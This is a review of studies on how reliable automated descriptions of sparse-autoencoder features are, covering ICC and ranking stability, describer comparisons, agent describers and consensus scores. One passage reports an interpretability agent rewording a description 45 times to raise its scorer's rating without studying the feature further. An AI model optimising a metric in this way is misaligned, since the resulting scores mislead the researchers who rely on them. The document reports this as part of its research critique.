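In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues ran five experiments that each changed only one step of the pipeline. In four, they described and scored the same SAE features several times, varying the corpus, the random draw of passages, the describer or the wording. In the fifth, they compared SAE architectures, because researchers often use description scores to argue that one architecture is more interpretable than another. They concluded that the choice of pipeline affects scores more than the choice of architecture does, and that lists of the best-scoring features rarely stay the same when the passages are redrawn. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first rests on a questionable comparison. The appendices also suggest that the experiment on random draws changed more than the passages shown to the describer.

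### The five experiments

Van der Ben and colleagues used an existing SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and trained their own, with 65,536 features, for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Both SAEs were trained on the Pile. Each test corpus contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and most experiments covered between 160 and 270 units per model.

In the standard setup, Google's small model Gemini Flash wrote a description from a unit's ten most activating passages in the Pile, then scored it by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The corpus experiment repeated this with C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. The draw experiment replaced the top ten passages with ten chosen at random from the unit's 100 most activating, and did this five times. In the describer experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a second description from the same top ten passages. In the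 paraphrase experiment, Gemini Flash reworded each description three times and scored all four versions on the same test passages.

The table gives the ICC for each change, meaning the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between units.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
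| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Describer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores repeat well when only the wording changes. When a different model describes the same passages, detection scores still repeat well, but simulation scores repeat only moderately or poorly. When the passages come from a new draw or a new corpus, every ICC is below 0.50, and simulation scores from one draw barely predict those from the next.

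Fuzzing scores are unreliable throughout. Van der Ben and colleagues infer from their low paraphrase ICCs that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning. But the average scores are only about 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance, and their standard deviation within a single draw is about 0.04. The scorer could barely do the task, so its scores contained little signal for a repeat measurement to reproduce. EleutherAI's staff had noticed the same weakness when their scorer failed to recognise wrongly marked passages. A scorer that could do the task might produce much more reliable fuzzing scores.

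### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Van der Ben and colleagues use top-k Jaccard lift to measure whether the same units rank highest under two conditions. They list the k best units under each condition and divide the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divide the result by k/(2N − k), which is approximately the value for two random lists of k units drawn from N.

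Suppose two draws each produce a top ten from 200 units, and two units appear in both lists. Together the lists contain 18 different units, so the Jaccard index is 2/18, or 0.111. The chance value is 10/390, or 0.026, so the lift is 4.3. If the lists shared one unit, the lift would be 2.1, and if they were identical, it would be 39.

| Lift at k = 10 (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
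|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Describer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

The main pattern is clearest in detection scores when the passages are redrawn. On Pythia, the average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the top tens from any two draws shared, on average, less than one unit. Errors largely cancel in an average over more than 200 units, but a unit is more likely to reach the top ten if its passages happened to raise its score.

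The describer experiment shows that the list of top units can change even when the ICC is good. Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.75 across the two describers, but their top tens shared only one unit (a lift of 2.6) and their top twenties shared six. One likely reason is that detection scores are coarse. With ten activating and ten non-activating test passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, and van der Ben and colleagues present seven example units whose detection scores are all 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Many units will therefore tie, and a single answer can move a unit into or out of the top ten. More test passages would separate the tied units.

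### What the draws changed

In the draw experiment, average simulation and purity scores varied greatly from one draw to the next.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

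The Pythia simulation average, which covers 239 units, varied by 0.65 between draws. If the draws had been independent for each unit, it would typically have varied by about 0.02. The Apertus averages rose and fell with it, although they came from a different language model, SAE and set of units. Some property of each draw must therefore have affected all the units in both models. One possible cause is a shared random seed, which could have made each draw take the same ranks from every unit's 100 passages. It could also have put the test passages in the same order for every unit, so that any scorer bias towards certain list positions would have shifted all the scores together.

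The test passages seem to have changed along with the sample sets. One Pythia unit got nearly the same description in all five draws, and in three of them the printed wording is identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"). Those three descriptions got simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the description stayed the same, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the noise to the test passages. The average scores support this. Simulation scores on Pythia averaged 0.19 over the five draws, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 in the other experiments with the same describer, scorer, corpus and SAE. Detection scores fell much less, from about 0.65 to 0.62, so worse descriptions probably don't account for most of the drop in simulation scores.

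It is also unclear what the pools of 100 passages contained. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of the 258 active Pythia units had ten or more activating passages in the Pile. For the other 115, a pool of 100 would have to include passages that did not activate the unit. If the researchers instead kept only the activating passages, some units would have had the same few passages in every draw.

The draw ICCs are still relevant to anyone who repeats the whole procedure with new passages, because that changes both the sample sets and the test passages. But they don't measure how much a description depends on the sample set, and they can't show how to improve the procedure. If most of the noise comes from the test passages, a laboratory can keep its descriptions and score each one on more text, but if it comes from the sample sets, the laboratory needs to show the describer more passages or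 write several descriptions per unit. To tell which source is larger, researchers would have to redraw the sample sets while keeping the test passages fixed, and then do the reverse.

### Why similar wording did not signal unstable scores

Comparing descriptions takes less computation than scoring them repeatedly, so van der Ben and colleagues tested whether similar wording predicts stable scores. They measured similarity with the cosine of embedding vectors and with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using a language model's representations. Neither measure predicted stable scores. On Pythia, descriptions from different draws were more similar than descriptions by different describers (average cosine 0.89 versus 0.85), but simulation scores were far less reliable across draws than across describers.

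This is not surprising if the draws changed the test passages, because a score depends on the test passages and the scorer as well as the description. A comparison of wordings checks only the description, and the unit for algebraic equations would have passed any such comparison.

A unit's descriptions can also score well in every corpus while having almost nothing in common. For one Apertus unit, the description was about headings when the passages came from the Pile, physical properties when they came from C4, the attribution of statements for Wikipedia, and assembly language for GitHub. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. In each corpus, Gemini Flash could evidently use a description of whatever the activating passages happened to have in common to tell them from random ones. Someone who saw only the four scores would think the unit was well understood.

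The embedding model generally gives high cosine similarities, which may also have hidden real differences in wording. Comparing the descriptions' predictions would avoid that problem but would not detect noise from the choice of test passages.

### Negative ICCs

Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICCs for simulation to mean that the rankings are less consistent than chance. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019), which they cite for their method, instead treats a negative ICC(1,1) as a poor estimate that small samples sometimes produce by chance. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) also reject the "worse than chance" reading. They had two language models grade chatbots' answers to clinical cases and found an ICC of −0.12 for GPT-4o's answers.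 Both graders had given those answers high marks, which left little variation between cases for the ICC to measure.

Chance alone doesn't explain the Apertus results. The 95% intervals run from −0.09 to −0.01 for simulation and from −0.11 to −0.05 for purity, and both exclude zero. But Liljequist and colleagues also show what happens to ICC(1,1) when some conditions produce higher scores for all units. If σ²(f) is the variance between units, σ²(c) the variance of the shifts between conditions, σ²(e) the remaining noise and k the number of conditions, then

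ICC(1,1) ≈ [σ²(f) − σ²(c)/k] / [σ²(f) + σ²(c) + σ²(e) − σ²(c)/k].

The result is negative whenever σ²(c)/k is larger than σ²(f). Liljequist and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use ICC(1,1) when such shifts are present.

The published averages, standard deviations and ICCs are enough to estimate these quantities. For simulation on Pythia, the shifts between draws have a variance of about 0.057. One fifth of that is 0.011, which is larger than the variance between units (about 0.009), so the ICC is slightly below zero. If the shifts are not counted as error, the ICC rises to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. For purity, the corresponding values are 0.12 and 0.01. The negative ICCs are therefore an artefact of the shared shifts, but the scores are still very unreliable when those shifts are excluded.

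### Small differences between units

An ICC can also be low because the units hardly differ. Psychologists call a version of this problem the reliability paradox, after *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word (*Reliability and statistical power*, 2026). They find this harder when the word and the ink don't match, and the effect appears even in small samples. But when researchers measure each person's effect twice, the two results often correlate weakly. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that when people differ little, an average effect is easier to demonstrate but the people are hard to rank.

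Detection scores partly fit this explanation. On Pythia, the draw experiment implies a standard deviation of about 0.024 for lasting differences between units and 0.051 for error. An error of 0.05 is one changed answer out of twenty, which is not large. If the units had differed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the same error would have given an ICC of about 0.79.

However, low variation doesn't explain why new draws of passages reduced reliability so much more than new describers did. The total variance of detection scores on Pythia was nearly the same in both experiments, about 0.003. About three quarters of that variance looked like lasting differences between units when the passages were fixed, but less than a fifth did when the passages were new. Much of the apparent difference between units in the fixed-passage experiment therefore probably came from the passages.

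The simulation errors are large in absolute terms. Even without the shared shifts, the error on Pythia has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. For an ICC of 0.75, the units' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.44.

### Describers and paraphrases

The describer results come from only two models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which are similar in size and capability. Two describers can't show much about how describers vary in general, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) repeats the advice to use at least three raters for an ICC. Agreement with a much stronger model or a human describer could be lower. GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer descriptions, so van der Ben and colleagues also tried limiting both describers to ten words. This lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus and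 made little difference on Pythia.

The effects of the fixed passages also count as signal in the detection ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85. Some units may have test passages that are easy to tell apart, and these units would score well with either description even if the descriptions differed in important ways.

In the paraphrase experiment, Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have preserved the aspects of the wording that it responds to. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Pythia with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. The ICC changed little for simulation (from 0.86 to 0.80) and detection (from 0.82 to 0.87), but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity. They also report that Gemini Flash's paraphrases gave more stable rankings on every score, but the lifts they list for Gemini Flash in this comparison are those for Apertus. With the Pythia lifts, the claim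 fails for fuzzing, where the lift is 17.5 for GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and 9.3 for Gemini Flash's.

The paraphrase ICCs also include any randomness in the scorer's answers, because Gemini Flash scored each version separately. Simulation still reached 0.86 and 0.93, so random variation in the scorer can't be the main reason simulation scores changed so much between draws. These experiments use only one scorer, so they don't show whether another would have given similar scores.

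### Corpora

A unit whose score changes from Wikipedia to source code may be specialized rather than badly measured. The descriptions of one Pythia unit were about bacteria and disease on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub, which suggests that the unit responds to infection in a broad sense. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another Pythia unit apparently responded to descriptions of products or technical processes on the Pile, but to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia. Its simulation score was 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia. This unit could be polysemantic, with each corpus showing only some of what it responds to.

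Van der Ben and colleagues accept that specialization could explain some of the corpus results, but argue that it can't explain poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text. Comparing these two corpora is a reasonable test, but their evidence is weak. They report a simulation lift of 0.68 for this pair on both models. In their appendix, 0.68 is also the Pythia average over all corpus pairs, while the Apertus average is 0.97, so the reported figure may not describe this pair at all.

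Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so the corpus ICCs include the same kind of noise as redrawing passages within one corpus. To isolate specialization, researchers could split the Pile in half and compare agreement between the halves with agreement between the Pile and C4. If the halves agreed no better than the two corpora, the instability would come from sampling.

Changing the corpus also left some units inactive. Of the 258 Pythia units active on the Pile, 215 were active on Wikipedia and 190 on all four corpora.

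### Pipeline against architecture

To compare how much the pipeline and the SAE architecture affect the scores, van der Ben and colleagues scored two more SAEs for each language model. Their other experiments used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest feature activations across a batch of tokens. They added a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of features so that the smaller groups can also rebuild the activations. They then estimated the percentage of variance in the scores due to each factor.

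| Share of variance, % (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Describer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These percentages come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on simulation in Pythia, and 11% instead of 15% for the effect of architecture on detection in Apertus. In both versions, the pipeline accounts for far more variance than the architecture.

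The comparison between corpus and architecture is not quite fair, because the researchers could track each unit's score across corpora but only the average score across architectures. Different SAEs have different features, which the researchers couldn't match. The average simulation scores on Pythia vary slightly more between architectures (0.60 to 0.76) than between corpora (0.57 to 0.71), yet in the table architecture accounts for 2% of the variance and corpus for 38%. The corpus share must include changes in individual units' scores, which largely cancel out in the averages used to compare architectures. Van der Ben and colleagues call the percentages approximate because the experiments don't cross all the factors.

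The gap between architectures' averages should be compared with how much those averages move when the pipeline changes. Which is larger depends on the score. For simulation on Pythia, the gap of 0.15 between architectures is larger than the shift from a new describer (0.01) or a paraphrase (0.04), about the same as the shift from a new corpus, and much smaller than the shift from a new draw (0.65). The shift between draws would cancel if every architecture used the same draw and it affected them all equally, but it would remain in comparisons between papers that used different draws.

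Van der Ben and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On Pythia the largest was −0.44, between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation. On Apertus, the averages and standard deviations in their appendix imply a d of about 0.7 for detection between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which averaged 0.70 and 0.62. That is usually considered medium to large, although they describe all the Apertus differences as small. It may still be weak evidence about architecture, because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the describer experiment, with Gemini Flash as describer and scorer. The two experiments probably differed mainly in which units they included.

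Low reliability also makes real differences between architectures look smaller. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that unreliable scores affect comparisons between groups as well as between individuals, contrary to common belief. Measurement error increases the standard deviation in the denominator of Cohen's d, which makes d smaller. With a reliability of 0.40, for example, a true d of 0.70 would appear as 0.44. The small differences that van der Ben and colleagues found could therefore mean that the architectures are similar, or that the scores are too noisy to distinguish them.

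### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend running a Stability Check before using description scores as evidence about an architecture. A researcher chooses one factor, preferably the random draw, runs the pipeline several times with only that factor changed, and calculates the ICC and the top-k Jaccard lift. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means the choice of top units is close to random. The draw experiment on Pythia took only 5,970 calls to a language model, or 25 per unit.

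In the draw experiment, all four scores would have failed the ICC criterion on both models. The lift criterion is much weaker. Two top-ten lists from 200 units need to share only one unit to reach a lift of 2.1 and pass, and two random lists share at least one about 41% of the time. Averaging over several pairs of draws makes an accidental pass less likely but does not raise the required lift. Fuzzing easily passes the lift criterion on both models, with lifts of 6.2 and 4.5, even though its scores are close to chance.

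The check also can't detect errors that repeat across draws. If the delay unit's 100 most activating passages were all about trains, every draw would lead to the same narrow description, and the unit would pass. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee validity. A sound comparison of architectures can fail the check, because it tests the ranking of units rather than the precision of averages. For such comparisons, researchers should report how much each architecture's average changes from draw to draw.

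The Minimum Reporting Checklist includes the corpus, its size and domain, the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the describer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. With this information, readers could see that two papers had used different corpora or describers and avoid comparing their scores directly. But the checklist omits the scorer, the scoring prompt and the test passages. Two laboratories could report identical details and still get different scores because one used Gemini Flash and ten random non-activating passages while the other used a stronger scorer and passages that activate similar features.

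## Comparisons of different describers on the same units

A second description of the same unit can help show whether a low score comes from the describer or the unit. If the second description scores much higher on the same test passages, the problem was the first description. If every describer fails, the problem is more likely the unit, provided the describers could have found a pattern with the passages and tools they had. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only two similar models on identical passages. Other researchers have compared weak models with strong ones, and standard pipelines with agents and human experts.

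### Changing the model, the prompt or the passages

Puri and colleagues designed FADE to separate bad descriptions from bad features. Besides purity, it gives each description three other scores. To measure clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random natural text:

clarity = |2P − 1|,

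where P is the share of pairs in which the new passage activates the unit more strongly. A clarity of 0.6 normally means that P is 0.8. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, comparing those that a model rates as clear examples of the concept with those it rates as unrelated. To measure faithfulness, the researchers scale the unit's activation up or down while the model is writing, and record how much more often the concept turns up than it does with the unit off.

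Different faults should produce different patterns in these scores. The description "belt" for the "under someone's belt" feature scores low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity, which indicates that it is close but imprecise. Low purity is harder to interpret because it can come from a polysemantic unit or, as with the delay unit, from a description that is too narrow.

Puri and colleagues had six models describe randomly chosen units, 1,000 in a typical experiment, and used GPT-4o mini to evaluate the descriptions.

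| Describer | Responsiveness | Purity | Clarity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Apart from the smallest model, the describers differ only modestly, and what the describer is given matters about as much as which model is used. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. Showing the describer 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features and from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons.

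Replacing the whole pipeline produced the largest gain. Descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had an average clarity of 0.43, while those from Puri and colleagues' own pipeline averaged 0.57. Much of Neuronpedia's low score therefore came from its descriptions rather than from the features, although Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their prompts, which probably raised their FADE scores. When they moved from an SAE with 16,000 features to one with 65,000, clarity fell to 0.29 for Neuronpedia and 0.46 for their own pipeline. The drop in both suggests that the larger SAE's features are harder to describe precisely.

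The ranking of describers also depends on the score used. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on descriptions that did well in simulation. This model had slightly higher clarity than Puri and colleagues' pipeline but much lower responsiveness and purity. Another method describes a feature using the words it makes the model more likely to produce, without using the passages that activate it. This method had the highest faithfulness of four methods (0.29, against 0.21 for the others) and the lowest clarity (0.38).

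All these figures are averages. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini have the same average responsiveness and purity, but they could still succeed on different units or describe the same unit in incompatible ways.

### Describers that run experiments

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, say that different language models often give divergent explanations of the same feature, though they offer this as motivation, not as a measured result. To address this, they use a describer that tests its own explanations. GPT-5 proposes four explanations from the ten passages that most activate a feature. It then writes new text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, runs the text through the network and reads the activation. It accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another test, depending on the result. It can accept several explanations for one feature.

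Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the standard Neuronpedia procedure, with GPT-5 as the describer in both. They tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. Generative accuracy, which measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the Neuronpedia procedure. Predictive accuracy on existing text differed much less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the Neuronpedia procedure.

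The standard procedure described one feature in Qwen3-4B as active on negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". The same model wrote both descriptions, so the improvement came from being able to run tests. However, SAGE keeps explanations that succeed at generating activating text, which is nearly what generative accuracy measures, so its large advantage on that score comes partly from how it selects explanations.

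An agent did no better than the standard pipeline on the standard scores. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked descriptions of 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, written with EleutherAI's Delphi software. They judged 19 inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven omitted the feature's main role of predicting the next token, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to test hypotheses, change activations and score drafts, and asked human interpretability experts to describe the same features using Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the scoring.

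| Average over 27 features | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary lists 58% for humans and 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the 58% is the detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The humans' average across all three was about 68%.

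Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better by their own criteria, which include covering weak activations and stating the feature's effects. An expert described one feature as active on "so" or "thus" before "far" and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Another expert description scored 30.5%, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Guessing would score 50% on average, so the scorer must have applied this description in a way that systematically picked the wrong passages.

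They take the results as weak evidence that the SAE features themselves limit the scores, since many features may have no clean one-sentence description. But a limit in the scorer would explain the human scores at least as well. The humans were 27 points behind Delphi on detection but less than two points behind on embedding similarity, the only one of the three scores that doesn't require a language model to apply the description. Giving the same descriptions to a stronger scorer, or to another person, would show how much of the gap comes from the scorer.

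The agent learned to write in Delphi's style, which the scorer rewards. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description scored higher than both Delphi and the agent. The agent's and Delphi's scores correlate at 0.81 across features, which Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute to similar descriptions. It could also mean that some features are easy to score well on with almost any reasonable description.

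### Three describers and a consensus score

When no correct description is known, researchers can check whether independent describers agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for this in *DECODE*, borrowing the idea from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

For each feature, they collected descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Software split each description into phrases and grouped phrases with similar embeddings into clusters. If a description contains p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p, so a long description counts no more than a short one. With three describers, the consensus score is

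consensus = (1/3) Σₖ [(Eₖ − 1)/2] · Wₖ,

where Eₖ is the number of describers that contributed to cluster k and Wₖ is the total weight of its phrases. A phrase from only one describer adds nothing, because Eₖ − 1 is then zero.

Suppose two describers write "late trains" for the delay unit and the third writes "late trains; late flights". The cluster for trains has all three describers and a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The cluster for flights has one describer, so the consensus is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the third describer had also overlooked the flights, the consensus would have been 1, so the more complete description lowered the score.

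Llama 3.1 70B then scored every description by detection and fuzzing, and a separate embedding score completed the set, giving nine scores per feature. People used the consensus phrases, the scores and 20 activating passages to assign each feature to one of five categories, in three stages:

1. They compared pairs of features with similar vectors to find concepts that the SAE had split arbitrarily. One feature was active on words starting with "sta" except "state", for instance, and its partner on "state" alone. Each description was accurate by itself, and the fault appeared only when an expert read the two side by side.
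2. They decided whether the descriptions of each remaining feature matched its activating passages.
3. For features that failed, they decided whether the describers had missed a pattern of spelling or syntax, had missed a topic or other context, or had no pattern to find.

Three experts each worked through the stages in about two hours and assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand. A classifier trained on those labels sorted the remaining features.

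| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern) | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

All three totals imply that bad features are a much bigger problem than bad descriptions, and Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE rather than refining the describers' prompts. The evidence is limited because nearly all the labels came from the classifier, which was inaccurate. To check the labels, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 233 features that the experts had inspected. Against these new labels, the experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the five categories equally and has a maximum of 1.

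The experts still identified many noisy features that the automatic scores missed. A rule based only on scores and feature similarity classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. The rule was lenient because its default cut-off for a good description was an average score of 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5.

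The label "noisy activation" also depends on the people and models who looked for a pattern. One expert read the describers' consensus phrase "missing", found few matches in the passages and marked the feature as needing revision. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed three labels for this reason. The other two experts always read the passages before the consensus and reversed none this way, so Kim and colleagues recommend that systems show the evidence first.

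### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

In the "missing" case, the consensus was right and the expert was initially wrong. For another feature, the consensus phrase was "careful examination of records", but an expert who checked it against the passages found several mismatches. In their case study, Kim and colleagues did not test how well the consensus score alone predicts whether a description is correct.

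How strongly agreement between describers suggests that a description is correct depends on why describers make mistakes. Suppose each describer is right about 60% of units. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong descriptions, two describers will seldom make the same mistake, so agreement is strong evidence that they are right. Now suppose the passages lead every describer to the same wrong description for 30% of units, and each describer is independently right six times in seven on the rest. Each is still right 60% of the time, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the description is correct.

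| | Share of units on which all agree | Share of those descriptions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two describers, independent errors | 38% | 96% |
| Three describers, independent errors | 22% | 99.7% |
| Two describers, shared misleading passages | 82% | 63% |
| Three describers, shared misleading passages | 74% | 60% |

When describers see the same passages, they agree more often, but their agreement is almost no evidence that their descriptions are correct. Adding a third describer makes agreement slightly weaker evidence, because describers misled by the passages always agree, while those who aren't misled sometimes disagree.

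Describers can also share weaknesses. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u" but was described as "short substrings", and they note that current models struggle to spot spelling patterns in a few examples. They estimate that about 15% of their features are best explained by their effect on the model's next output, and that every automated method gets these wrong by describing input patterns. For one such feature, Delphi's description scored 85.5% on detection, while the human description, which identified the effect, scored 55%. Several models could agree on Delphi's description, and it would still predict activations well, but it would not explain what switching the feature off would do.

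Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the describers have different passages and different abilities. The descriptions in DECODE partly meet this condition, since Llama received passages from the whole activation range, while the GPT and Gemini descriptions came from Neuronpedia and were based on other inputs. These differences also make disagreement harder to interpret. If only Llama's description mentions flights, Llama may be the better describer, or it may have been the only one given a passage about flights. Two describers can also disagree without either being wrong, for example when each identifies a different part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. A consensus score penalises this kind of disagreement, whereas Han and colleagues allow several explanations.

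### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Neuron 4e:55 is part of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. The neuron is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper presented it as a textbook case of unrelated concepts in one neuron, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. That shared description lasted until 15 October 2026, when *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* described the neuron as responding to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car seen at an angle. Its author, Nick Cammarata, co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He was looking at images he had seen hundreds of times, so the same describer had described the same examples in two different ways.

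The V-shape description accounts for cases that "cats and cars" leaves out. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its activation. These examples are better evidence than any number of people agreeing with the new description, but they don't give an error rate. To measure one, someone would have to collect pointed and rounded images without first looking at the activations, then count the failures. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. If the neuron is more active on a cat than on an equally sharp V on a road sign, "V shape" alone is too broad.

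The usual scoring methods might not distinguish between the two descriptions. In a test on the most activating images and random ones, a scorer could use either description to pick out the cats and cars. The two descriptions lead to different predictions for pool tables and bullet trains, but random images seldom include these.

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalization, rather than superposition, would then explain why polysemantic neurons respond to varied things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition.

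The numbers attracted the most attention, but they come from quite different measurements.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Describer | GPT-4, in one pass | Cammarata with modern AI tools | Goodfire audit with modern AI tools |
| What counts | Passing an automated criterion | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
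| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, so simpler neurons can't explain the difference. Sampling error is also small, since the 95% interval for 70% of 500 neurons is roughly 66% to 74%. But the describer, the tools, the effort and the criterion all changed. Even the 2023 figure depends on the criterion. It is 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons, but OpenAI counted just over 1,000 with descriptions scoring at least 0.8.

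The Qwen figure also uses a different model and a different unit, the pole, which is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Because poles are counted separately, a neuron with a different role in each direction can pass twice. If 90% of poles pass and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both pass in 81% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls the work a solid contribution but says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

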